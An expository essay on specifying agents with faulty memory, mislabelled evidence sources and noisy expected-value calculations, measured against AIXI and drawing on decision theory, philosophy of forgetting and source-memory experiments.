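The driver's best plan can look wrong to him once he is on the road. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two times in three, so when he arrives at an intersection, he assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he now picks a new probability for this intersection and any later one, the best choice is to continue with probability 1/3. He would change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. The only plan he would not change is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's 4/3.

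Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency. In their analysis, according to the article *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, a driver at one intersection treats his choice at the other as fixed. If he would continue at the other with probability 2/3, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, but they also find the other way of reasoning intuitive and do not choose between the two.

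A specification has to state which of these the agent does, because otherwise it does not determine the agent's behaviour. Orseau and Ring in effect choose the bar. Their optimal agent follows the random policy with the highest value from the start, when the memory is still empty:

$$\tilde\pi^*=\arg\max_{\tilde\pi}\sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu(\text{empty memory})$$

This agent no longer assumes that its memory is true. Each environment $\nu$ has its own way of writing memories, and the policy has to do well on average across all environments. But the formula does not specify what the agent should believe about its past when it is in a particular memory state.

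### Inferring the past from the present

An agent that has only its present memory, and doesn't know how many steps have passed, can ask how likely each environment was to produce that memory at some point. Orseau and Ring define the probability of a memory state $m$ as

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q\text{ shows }m\text{ at step }t}\gamma_t$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a weight on step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the step weights. An environment gets credit for every step at which it shows $m$. This version of the formula covers an agent that only observes.

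Suppose the step weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and two environments have equal prior weight. The first shows the memory only at step 3, so it gets 1/8. The second shows it at every step from 2 onwards, so it gets 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2. The odds are therefore 4 to 1 in favour of the second environment. The agent can work out which step it is at in the same way. Step 2 gets 1/4 from the second environment, and step 3 gets 1/8 from each. Dividing by the total weight of 5/8 gives each of these steps a probability of 2/5.

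The step weights are necessary because an environment can produce the same memory infinitely often, and equal weights on infinitely many steps have no finite sum. Later steps must therefore count for less, but the problem doesn't determine how much less. Orseau and Ring use the agent's weights on future reward. As a result, an impatient agent will estimate a lower age for itself than a patient agent with the same memory and prior would, even though impatience is not evidence of age.

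The agent's action can depend on the choice of weights. Suppose the prize is behind the right door in the first environment and the left door in the second, and the agent can again take a safe reward of 0.8.

| How steps count | Odds, first to second environment | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Weights halve at each step, every appearance counts | 1 to 4 | Left door or safe option, equally good |
| Weights fall by a tenth at each step, every appearance counts | 1 to 11 | Left door |
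| Weights halve at each step, only the first appearance counts | 1 to 2 | Safe option |
| Equal weights, only the first appearance counts | 1 to 1 | Safe option |

Counting only the first appearance would remove the need for step weights. Orseau and Ring mention this option but doubt that it would give the memory's true probability. It would also give full credit to an environment that lists every possible memory state one after another, no matter what the agent remembers.

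Piccione and Rubinstein face a similar choice about what an absentminded driver should believe about where he is. One rule counts every visit to an intersection. The other gives each trip its own probability and divides it among the visits on that trip. They have no firm view on which is right, but they show how someone could exploit a driver who uses the second rule. Suppose chance puts him on a road with one intersection or a road with two, with equal probability, and all three intersections look the same. He always continues, and at each intersection someone offers him a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. Under the second rule he thinks the two roads are equally likely, so he accepts every time. On the long road he accepts twice and loses $2, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip.

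The same bet would work against an agent that counts only the first appearance of a memory. This somewhat supports counting every appearance, at least for agents whose memory states repeat. The bet cannot work against an agent that adds an entry to its memory at every step, because that agent never has the same memory twice.

### Adding the agent's own actions

When the agent acts, its memory depends partly on what it did, which makes the calculation circular. To choose now, the agent must predict what it will do at the next step. At that step it will know only its new memory, so it will have to consider every earlier state that could have produced that memory and what it would have done in each. One of those states is the present one, where it has not yet chosen. AIXI avoids this circularity because it knows its past.

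Orseau and Ring break the circle by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, with equal weight on all sequences of the same length:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_t\frac{\gamma_t}{|A|^t}\,\#\{a_{1:t}: q(a_{1:t})_t=m\}$$

The symbol # stands for the number of action sequences that lead environment $q$ to show $m$ at step $t$. In effect, the agent assumes it has been acting at random.

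They illustrate this with a "copycat" environment, whose memory state is the list of the agent's actions. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the memory is a string of twenty 1s. An agent that always chooses 1 would certainly have this memory after twenty steps in the copycat environment. But only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences produces it, so the formula divides the copycat's weight by about a million.

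This discards information the agent has. In the first theorem, the agent used its knowledge of its own policy to recognize a false history. Here it gives equal weight to pasts full of actions it would never have taken. Weighting the sequences by the agent's actual policy would be more accurate, but the policy depends on the probabilities, so the definition would be circular again. Orseau and Ring say that their formula makes it possible to define an agent by equations similar to AIXI's, but they do not give those equations. They also suggest that there may be no perfect, canonical way to assign probabilities to memories.

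### A penalty on late memories

*Solomonoff induction without perfect memory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts the same kind of inference for an agent that only predicts. It treats the agent's entire present state as one natural number, and a hypothesis as a program that generates a sequence of such numbers. A hypothesis qualifies if its sequence contains the present number. The numbers before it are the agent's past and those after it are its future, and the agent infers both from its present state.

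The post multiplies each hypothesis's usual weight by a factor that gets smaller the later the memory appears. It designs this penalty to suppress two spurious hypotheses equally:

- The "timeless" hypothesis computes the true world silently, takes the agent's present memory from it and displays that memory forever. It avoids the penalty on age, but its program is longer.
- The "Boltzmann brain" hypothesis takes its name from an idea in cosmology, an observer whose memories arise by chance. A program that simply counts upwards is an example, since it eventually reaches every number, including the one that encodes the agent's memory. Its program is very short, but the memory appears extremely late.

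If an agent is 1,000 steps old and has added one bit to its memory at each step, the timeless program has to contain the number 1,000 to stop at the right point. This takes about ten bits, which divides the program's weight by about 1,000. The counting program reaches the agent's memory only after roughly $2^{1000}$ steps.

A penalty of one over the logarithm of the age treats the timeless hypothesis and the counting program equally. The true hypothesis loses a factor of 10, since the logarithm of 1,000 to base 2 is about 10. The timeless hypothesis loses a factor of 1,000 for its length and nothing for its age, while the counting program loses a factor of 1,000 for its age. Each ends up with about 100 times less weight than the true hypothesis, ignoring that the counting program is shorter.

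Orseau and Ring's formula gives too much weight to the timeless hypothesis. If the weights halve at each step, the true world's weight is multiplied by $2^{-1000}$ at step 1,000, while the timeless one's is divided by only about 1,000, so the agent would be almost certain that the world had frozen. They suggest weights that shrink more slowly, $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$, as the closest possible to equal weights. But the timeless program can specify the step in just as few bits, so the two hypotheses only tie. In one of their own examples, where the memory consists only of 1s, a world that adds a 1 at each step and a world that never changes get the same weight.

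The post can do better because its design differs in two ways. It gives the timeless hypothesis an age of zero even though that hypothesis shows the memory at every step, so only the first appearance matters. It also compares hypotheses only for the one memory the agent has, so the probabilities of all possible memories don't need a finite sum, and the penalty can fall more slowly than Orseau and Ring's step weights.

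Belief in a frozen world harms an agent's predictions more than its choices. Every action has the same value in a frozen world, so the agent's other hypotheses determine which action is best. But some agents, such as Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version of AIXI, accept any action within a small margin of the best. If such an agent is nearly certain that the world is frozen, the expected differences between actions may all fall inside that margin, so it could choose any of them.

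The post's requirement of equal suppression is also a choice, and it works poorly with the logarithmic penalty. Suppose the true laws of the world take 100 bits more to write down than the counting program. The counting program then starts with an advantage of $2^{100}$, which a suppression factor of 100 hardly reduces. The suppression grows while the advantage stays constant, so the true laws eventually outweigh the counting program, but only after more than $10^{32}$ steps. Unequal suppression works much better here. A penalty of one over the square root of the age would suppress the timeless hypothesis by a factor of about 32 instead of 100, and would reduce the counting program to about $2^{-395}$ of the weight of the true laws, even with its initial advantage.

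A commenter on *Solomonoff induction without perfect memory* pointed out a further problem if an agent can compress its memories. If it stored 1,000 steps in 100 bits, the counting program would reach that memory after about $2^{100}$ steps. The logarithmic penalty would then leave the counting program with a tenth of the truth's weight, before accounting for its shorter length. How strongly the penalty suppresses the counting program therefore depends on how the agent stores its evidence, even when the evidence is the same.

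### Doing without a true past

The post also considers an agent that keeps no record from one step to the next. The agent infers a probability for its next state from its present state alone, moves to that state, and repeats the inference. The laws it infers can drift from step to step, whereas in ordinary Solomonoff induction the laws of the world stay fixed while the agent learns more about them. The agent can't notice the drift because it has no earlier laws to compare with the current ones.

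*Law without law* (2017) builds a theory of physics on a similar question: how probable is an observer's future state, given its current one, including its memory? It uses algorithmic information theory to derive that observers will seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. The theory does not assume an objective world, which emerges only as a long-run statistical regularity. The paper claims that this dissolves the Boltzmann brain problem, without the specially designed penalty that the forum post uses.

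This approach is less suited to describing a faulty memory, because calling a memory false requires a true history to compare it with, and a theory that starts from the present state alone doesn't include one. Orseau and Ring keep the true history separate from the agent's memory, so an analyst can identify which entry the environment changed even when the agent has no way to find out.

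## Specifying confusion about where evidence came from

A person can remember exactly what they heard and still be wrong about who said it. In the two-door example, source A is correct 90% of the time and source B only 60%, so a report is much stronger evidence if it came from A. An agent that remembers both reports but mixes up their sources will give each report the wrong weight.

### Why AIXI cannot mix up its sources

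AIXI's history contains actions and percepts, with no separate entry for a source. When A says "left", the history gains a sound or a line of text. Sources exist only within hypotheses. One program in the universal mixture may contain two speakers of different accuracy, while another contains a single speaker who sometimes lies. AIXI weighs these programs against the whole history, which still includes the voice, the time and everything else the speaker ever said. It can therefore infer the source again whenever it needs to, as accurately as the evidence ever allowed.

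AIXI can still be unsure who spoke, for example if two voices sound alike, but that is ignorance and not a fault. Someone could also forge A's signature on a report, but the forgery would be a fact about the world, and AIXI would consider hypotheses in which people forge signatures. AIXI can never know who spoke and later get it wrong.

An agent can become confused about where evidence came from when it keeps a summary instead of the full history. Suppose its memory $m$ is a list of entries, each with a content $c$ ("the prize is on the left"), a source label $\ell$ ("A") and perhaps a stored degree of belief. The entries don't include the speaker's voice or other details, so the agent can't use them to check the label.

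The specification must also define what counts as a source, because the hypotheses in the mixture don't share a list of sources. One way is to define sources by something in the percepts, such as a voice or a sender's address. The true source $s$ of each entry is then a fact about the true history, so an analyst can look it up even if the agent can't.

### Label errors and two ways to update

The label-error distribution $\lambda(\ell\,|\,s)$, which generates the fault, gives the probability that a report from source $s$ has the label $\ell$ in memory. The specification must also state what the agent believes about its labels.

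A fault-aware agent considers every source that could be behind each label. Its probability for a hypothesis $H$, such as "the prize is on the left", is

$$P(H\,|\,m)\;\propto\;P(H)\prod_i\sum_s P(s)\,\lambda(\ell_i\,|\,s)\,P(c_i\,|\,H,s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is how common source $s$ is, and $P(c_i\,|\,H,s)$ is the chance that it would give this report if $H$ were true. A fault-unaware agent takes each label as correct:

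$$P(H\,|\,m)\;\propto\;P(H)\prod_i P(c_i\,|\,H,\,s=\ell_i)$$

*A Memory-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2002), an economic model of limited memory, makes the fault-unaware assumption. People in the model draw inferences as if their memories were accurate, so they overreact in some cases and underreact in others. Wrong labels can also have both effects, because an unaware agent gives too much weight to a report from B that it remembers as A's, and too little to a report from A that it remembers as B's.

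Both formulas assume that the contents are correct, that each entry comes from a separate report, and that the sources and label errors of different entries are independent. A more general version for AIXI replaces $\lambda$ with a rule $\kappa(m\,|\,e_{1:t})$ for how the agent summarises its percepts. For an agent that has only observed so far, the weight of an environment $\nu$ becomes

$$w(\nu\,|\,m)\;\propto\;w_\nu\sum_{e_{1:t}}\nu(e_{1:t})\,\kappa(m\,|\,e_{1:t})$$

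The sum covers every sequence of percepts that could have left the agent with this memory. If the memory keeps every percept in order, only one sequence is possible and the formula reduces to AIXI's ordinary update.

### Two doors with unreliable labels

Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60% of the time, each report is equally likely to come from either source, and each label is wrong 20% of the time. A report labelled A then has an 80% chance of coming from A and a 20% chance of coming from B, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. A report labelled B is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

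The agent remembers "A: left" and "B: right". If the prize is on the left, the probability of these contents given the labels is 0.84 × 0.34 = 0.2856. If it is on the right, the probability is 0.16 × 0.66 = 0.1056. The odds for left are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.730, so the safe option at 0.8 is now better.

| Agent | Its probability for left | Choice | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
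| Exact, with reliable labels | 0.857 | Left door | 0.857 |
| Aware that 20% of labels are wrong | 0.730 | Safe option | 0.8 |
| Unaware that 20% of labels are wrong | 0.857 | Left door | 0.730 |

With these particular memories, the unaware agent earns 0.07 less than the aware one. Over all the pairs of reports it might receive, an agent with the full history earns 0.889 on average, the aware agent 0.864 and the unaware agent 0.850. Unreliable labels therefore lower the average by about 0.025 even if the agent allows for them, and trusting them lowers it by another 0.014.

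The aware agent would still open the left door if fewer than about 9.6% of labels were wrong. But its choice also depends on how common each source is. If only one report in five came from A, a report labelled A would be equally likely to be from either source and would be right only 75% of the time.

Suppose the agent also knows that each source gave exactly one report. The labels must then be either both right or both wrong. If each label is independently wrong 20% of the time, the odds that both are right are 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1. The probability of left is now 0.815, and the left door is again the better choice. If the agent instead swaps the two labels 20% of the time, the probability is 0.714. The specification must therefore state the joint distribution of the label errors.

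### How often people get the source wrong

Psychologists measure label errors in source-monitoring experiments. In *An Analysis of Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory*, Slotnick, Klein and colleagues (2000) played 24 students 80 words, half in a male voice and half in a female voice. The students then read these words mixed with 40 new ones and rated their confidence that each word was new, spoken by the man or spoken by the woman. In a second experiment, 27 students heard 64 words twice each and rated the voice on a single scale.

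In about a quarter of the voice ratings for old words, students favoured neither voice. In the rest, they favoured the wrong voice about 38% of the time for words heard once and 19% for words heard twice. The 19% error rate is close to the 20% in the example. With a 38% error rate, the aware agent's probability for left would be only about 0.60.

A common model of such data gives a simple mechanism for $\lambda$. The person recognises an old word with probability $D$, and then remembers its source with probability $d$. If they don't remember the source, they guess A with probability $a$. A recognised word from A therefore gets the wrong label with probability $(1-d)(1-a)$. An error rate of 20% could mean that the person remembers the source 60% of the time and otherwise guesses with $a = 1/2$.

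In this model a person either remembers the source or doesn't. Slotnick and colleagues found that a model in which source memory varies continuously in strength generally fitted better, although one of their tests in the first experiment favoured the all-or-nothing model. When their students were most confident, the share of wrong voices fell from 38% to 20% in the first experiment and from 19% to 8% in the second. An agent in the two-door example should therefore store how sure it is of each label. It would open the left door if 8% of its labels were wrong, but not if 19% were.

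People also use the content of a message to guess its source. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands, each randomly labelled as coming from an advertisement or an independent testing institute. The students memorised digits for about ten minutes and then took a surprise test. They had mostly forgotten the labels, and they tended to attribute implausible statements to advertising whatever the label had been.

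So $\lambda$ can depend on the content as well as the source. Suppose the agent remembers the source 60% of the time, but otherwise labels any report of "left" as A's and any report of "right" as B's, perhaps because it already suspects that the prize is on the left. It still gets 20% of labels wrong on average. But with the memories "A: left" and "B: right", the probability of left is now 0.668, and the unaware agent loses 0.13 instead of 0.07. If the memories were "A: right" and "B: left", an agent that knew its own habit could rely on both labels completely, because it never guesses them.

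Guesses also depend on how common each source is. In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, people who had forgotten a statement's source were more likely to guess that it was an advertisement if they had seen many advertisements. These participants remembered sources comparatively well, so a rate measured in one experiment may not apply to another. In *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) tested whether people remembered if words had appeared at the top or bottom of a screen. They recruited 80 people and excluded 19 under rules that required better-than-chance memory for both words and positions. The exclusions suited a study of the speed of memory decisions, but an error rate from the remaining participants would probably underestimate the rate for people in general.

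A person can even retain a source label without recognising the content. In *Source memory for unrecognized items*, Starns, Hicks and colleagues found that people could name the source of words they had wrongly called new. This happened when the experimenters told participants that 25% of the test words were old, which made them cautious about calling a word old, but not when the stated figure was 75%. A specification should therefore allow an agent to lose the content and the label separately.

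These experiments can supply a label-error distribution, but they mostly don't show what people believe about their own errors. A person may trust a guessed label fully when making a decision, but give it little weight if they know it is a guess.

### One report counted as two

An agent can also remember one report as two. Suppose B says "left" and the agent stores this twice, once as B's report and once as A's. The correct probability of left is 0.6, so the agent should take the safe option. But if it treats the entries as two independent reports, it gets odds of 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1 for left, a probability of 0.931. It then opens the left door and loses 0.2.

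The label-error distribution cannot describe this fault, because it applies to each entry separately. The specification also needs a probability $\delta$ that two entries come from the same report. For the memories "A: left" and "B: left", suppose that with probability $\delta$ both entries are copies of a single report from B, and that otherwise the two sources gave independent reports. The odds for left are then

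$$\frac{(1-\delta)\times0.54+\delta\times0.6}{(1-\delta)\times0.04+\delta\times0.4}$$

At $\delta=0.2$ the probability of left is 0.831, and the agent should still open the door. The safe option is better when $\delta$ is above about 0.275. Seeing that both entries say "left" raises the probability that they are copies from 20% to about 30%, because copies always agree and independent reports often don't.

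*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) studies double counting in groups, which it calls persuasion bias. People talk to each other repeatedly but don't allow for the possibility that they may be hearing the same information again. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate. An earlier paper by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), describes such people as acting as if those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with useful information.

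In the two-door example, a repeated report can outweigh a more accurate one. Suppose the agent hears A say "left" once, hears B's report of "right" from several people, and counts each repetition as new evidence. After it has heard B's report six times, its odds for left have fallen from 9:1 to about 0.8:1, so it thinks right is more likely. After nine times, it opens the right-hand door, although the correct probability of left is still 0.857.

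DeMarzo and his co-authors also show that persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many issues line up along a single left-right spectrum. This prediction can be tested, as a specification requires. In a later model, from Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg's *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (2019), voters all receive the same biased newspaper's report and then share information on social media. They ignore the correlation between what they hear from one another, so they can count the newspaper's report many times.

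The persuasion model gives a definite rule for double counting and derives the rule's effects on a whole group. It assumes that people never correct for repetition, so it does not cover an agent that suspects some of its evidence is repeated and adjusts accordingly.

### Memory with only a few states

An agent could avoid storing labels by keeping only its current degree of belief. After the two reports, it would store "left: 0.857" and forget how it arrived at this number. The number is enough for choosing a door now, but not always for updating correctly later. If the agent hears a recording of A's report, it can't tell that it has already counted that report, and counting it again raises the odds from 6 to 1 to 54 to 1. If it learns instead that A was only guessing, the correct probability of left is 0.4, but the agent no longer knows how much of the 0.857 came from A.

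*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) studies how an agent should update if its memory has only a few possible states. The agent receives a series of informative signals, and after each one there is a fixed chance that it must choose between two actions. Its memory is a finite-state automaton, which moves from one state to another according to the latest signal. Wilson finds the best rule for these moves by treating the problem as a game in which a new player takes over at each memory state in each period. All the players want the same payoff, but each knows only the current memory state.

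Some apparent biases follow from the best rule, including "stickiness", a reluctance to change one's mind. To see why stickiness can help, suppose an agent receives a long series of independent reports about the prize, each right 60% of the time, and eventually has to open a door. It has three memory states: "left", "unsure" and "right". Each report moves it one step towards the door it names, and if the agent is unsure when it has to choose, it tosses a coin. In the long run it picks the correct door about 63% of the time, compared with 60% if it relied on a single report.

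Now suppose that the agent ignores nine out of ten contrary reports at random when it is in the "left" or "right" state. It then picks the correct door about 68% of the time. Those states are no more reliable than before, at about 69%, but the agent spends less time in the "unsure" state, where it has no useful information. If it ignored no reports, a single contrary one would erase what it had learned.

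*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* also derives confirmation bias and belief polarization from the best rule. These are faults when compared with AIXI, but not when compared with the best possible rule for a memory of that size. Wilson's *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014) proves that, under a stated condition, an extra memory state strictly increases the agent's expected payoff, so the limit lowers the expected payoff even of an agent that uses its memory perfectly.

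Wilson's model gives a benchmark for a limited memory and derives the updating rule from it. But it is a theory of how to summarise evidence, and its agent never moves to the wrong memory state by mistake. The states also have no source labels unless the modeller adds them. With two sources and two possible reports, remembering one labelled report takes four states, and remembering two in order takes sixteen.

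### Forgotten evidence and the right belief afterwards

Standard Bayesian updating has no rule for forgetting. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, an agent that updates on information gives it probability 1 and keeps it there through all later updates. Philosophers have therefore asked what a rational agent should believe after it loses evidence, or when it has reason to distrust its memory.

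The best-known example comes from Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). A traveller goes to Shangri La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. He keeps his memories if he goes by the mountains, but if he goes by the sea, a device replaces them on arrival with memories of the mountain route. The coin lands heads. On the way he is certain of this, but once he arrives, he knows he would have the same memories either way. Arntzenius argues that his probability for heads should fall from 1 to 1/2, even though his memory is accurate and nobody has interfered with it.

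This is the fault-aware update with an extreme label-error distribution, where the label always says "mountains". Arntzenius notes that the case extends to devices that work only some of the time, as long as the traveller knows the chance of each memory on each route. The label-error distribution specifies these chances. For example, if the device works on 20% of sea journeys, the memory of the mountains is five times as likely after heads as after tails, and the probability of heads is 5/6.

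The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested to Arntzenius that the traveller's degree of belief should instead become completely vague. Arntzenius replies by imagining a companion who never looks out of the window and whose memory the device does not alter. The companion should keep a probability of 1/2 for heads throughout. On arrival both travellers know the same amount about the coin, so it would be odd if the one who looked out of the window had to have a vaguer belief.

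The talk *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* uses the case to ask whether beliefs should depend only on present evidence or also on past evidence. A specification can use both standards if it keeps them separate. An exact agent with the true history is certain of heads, so by that benchmark the traveller's credence of 1/2 is too low. But an agent that has only the traveller's memory state cannot update any better.

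*Person moments make sense of anthropics* similarly treats an agent's past degrees of belief as one more source of information. It holds that if memory loss changes how these past beliefs relate to the agent's present ones, the agent should update in the usual way. An agent that finds "left: 0.857" in its memory would then treat this as a report from its earlier self and need to know how reliable such reports are.

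Michael Titelbaum proposes a general rule for forgetting in his book *Quitting Certainties*. Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, explains that the rule compares what the agent is certain of at two times, $t$ and $u$. If $G$ is everything it has become certain of in between and $L$ is everything it has stopped being certain of, then

$$P_u(H\,|\,L)=P_t(H\,|\,G)$$

In words, if the agent now supposes that what it forgot is true, its belief should match what it would have believed before forgetting, had it also known what it has since learned. If it has forgotten nothing, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose the two-door agent forgets A's report and learns nothing new. Its probability for left should be 0.4, based on B's report alone. If it then supposes that A said "left", its probability should return to 0.857, and it does because A's report multiplies the odds by 9.

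Titelbaum's rule is a consistency condition between beliefs at different times. It does not specify how likely the agent is to forget or mislabel something, and it does not require the agent's certainties to be true. An agent that becomes certain a report came from A when it came from B can satisfy the rule and still act like the fault-unaware agent.

Smith raises a different objection, that people usually forget gradually. Suppose someone rolls a six and slowly forgets the result over the next year. Their probability for six should fall gradually from 1 to 1/6. Under Titelbaum's rule, it should drop to 1/6 as soon as they stop being certain, unless they are still certain of something else relevant, such as that they seem to remember a six. But that certainty can also fade, which causes the same problem. Smith doubts that every small loss of confidence involves ceasing to be certain of something.

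A memory rule with an error rate that grows over time can produce a gradual decline in confidence. Suppose the content of the agent's memory is always "six", but with probability $g$ it is a random guess that has replaced the original memory. The agent's probability for six is then $(1-g)+g/6$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 1/6 as $g$ rises from 0 to 1. The probability can fall while the memory stays the same because the agent starts again from its prior and its present memory at each moment, instead of updating its previous belief. The agent must be certain of the present content of its memory and know how $g$ changes with time. Smith questions whether people meet the first requirement, since they may be unsure even of what they seem to remember.

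## Specifying errors in calculating expected value

An agent can remember both reports, know which source gave each one and update its beliefs exactly, yet still miscalculate the expected values of its options. In the two-door example, the correct values are 0.857 for the left door, 0.8 for the safe option and 0.143 for the right door. AIXI finds such values by averaging over every possible future, but real agents have to approximate that average by sampling, rounding or stopping early.

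One can specify errors in calculating expected value as random noise in each option's value, as a rule that makes the agent more likely to choose better options, or as a limit on the size of the errors. Whichever model one uses, it matters whether the errors are independent, whether they are biased, and whether they change with the stakes.

### Random noise on each value

The noise model adds an error $\eta$ to the exact value $V$ of each action $a$ after a history $h$:

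$$\hat V(h,a)=V(h,a)+\eta(h,a)$$

The agent then takes the action with the highest $\hat V$. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The agent wrongly takes the safe option if the errors reverse the gap of 0.057. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 0.141, so this happens about 34% of the time. The right door's value is low enough that the chance of choosing it is negligible. The agent earns 0.838 on average, about 0.02 less than an exact agent.

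Noise of this size could come from sampling. If an agent simulated opening the left door 12 times and counted the prizes, its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The safe option involves no chance, so the agent would make no error in valuing it and would choose wrongly only if it counted nine or fewer prizes, which happens 24% of the time.

If noise affects both options and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the agent chooses wrongly 10% of the time. If the errors are identical, it always chooses correctly, however large the errors are. A systematic error on one kind of option is much worse. For example, an agent that always undervalues doors by 0.1 takes the safe option every time.

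If the agent's error is different each time it calculates, averaging four calculations halves the noise and lowers the rate of wrong choices to 21%, and averaging 25 lowers it to 2%. Repeating the calculation doesn't help if the error is always the same, as with a program's rounding error.

If all the rewards are 100 times larger and the noise stays at 0.1, the gap is 5.7 and the agent practically never chooses wrongly. But sampling noise grows in proportion to the rewards, so if both values had sampling noise instead, the agent would still be wrong 34% of the time.

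### The optimizer's curse

Noise also makes the agent overestimate the value of the option it chooses. Its estimate for that option averages 0.890, but the option's true value averages 0.838. This happens because the agent is more likely to choose an option whose error is positive, even though each estimate is correct on average before the choice.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth 0, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. The average disappointment grows with the number of options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options.

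The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then wins without needing a lucky error. A correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) reports that a mistake in their simulation had made it seem to shrink much faster than it does:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
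| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Planning ahead can increase the overestimate, because AIXI's formula contains a $\max$ for every future step. Suppose the agent always has two equally good actions and its calculation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at every step of the plan. Without discounting, each step adds at least 0.056 to the estimate, so an agent that plans 20 steps ahead overestimates its expected total reward by more than 1.1. If the calculation adds noise only once, to the total value of each first action, the overestimate is 0.056. A specification should therefore state where in the calculation the noise enters.

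### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a computed value as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose the true values of options have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and both are normally distributed. The corrected estimate is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat V-m)$$

The original estimates are unbiased for any given true values, but the agent knows its estimates and not the true values, so it needs the expected value given the estimates. The noisier the calculation, the closer this expected value is to the prior mean $m$. If the prior and the noise level are right, the agent's chosen option is, on average, worth what the agent expects.

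When all options have the same prior and the same noise, the correction makes the agent's expectations more accurate but doesn't change the order of the options, so the agent makes the same choices. The order can change when some values are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an almost exact label of 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60.

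If the agent's prior is that boxes contain 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, its corrected estimate for the box labelled 60 is about 49, so it rightly takes the box labelled 50. With a prior standard deviation above about 5.8, it would still take the wrong box.

Other commenters asked where the prior should come from, and one suspected that a bad prior would only hide old mistakes. An agent with many similar options can estimate the prior from how widely their computed values vary, but an agent with only two options has little to estimate from. Statisticians call this kind of estimation hierarchical modelling, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's analysis as hierarchical.

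A correct prior improves the agent's average result but can make particular mistakes more common. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a door and a guaranteed 0.8. The doors are worth 0.7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent's calculation of each door's value has noise of the same size. An agent with the correct prior should open a door only if the computed value is above 0.9, which earns it 0.803 on average. An agent that trusts its computed values earns 0.798, slightly less than if it never opened a door. But when a door is worth 0.857, the agent with the correct prior opens it only 33% of the time, compared with 72% for the trusting agent.

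AIXI has no use for such a prior because it is never uncertain about what a calculation will yield. Its history already fixes the exact value of each action.

### Choice probabilities that rise with value

The Boltzmann model, which gives better options a higher probability, usually serves as a convenient description of behaviour. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive a more general version from the resources that deciding uses. Their agent has a default policy $p_0$, which it would follow without deliberating. Deliberation changes this to a new policy $p$ and uses more resources the further $p$ is from $p_0$.

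They make three assumptions about the cost of arriving at an outcome: it depends only on the outcome's probability, the costs of successive steps add up, and less probable outcomes have higher costs. The cost must then be $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability and $\beta$ is a constant. They compare this to squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box, which takes work proportional to $-\log p$.

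If $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the agent chooses the policy that maximises expected value minus the cost of deliberation:

$$\sum_a p(a)\Big(U(a)-\frac{\log p(a)-\log p_0(a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The solution is

$$p(a)=\frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b}p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

When $\beta$ is 0, the agent keeps its default. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty on deliberation shrinks and the agent approaches exact maximisation. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) likewise obtains maximum expected utility as the limit where the penalty for using resources is negligible.

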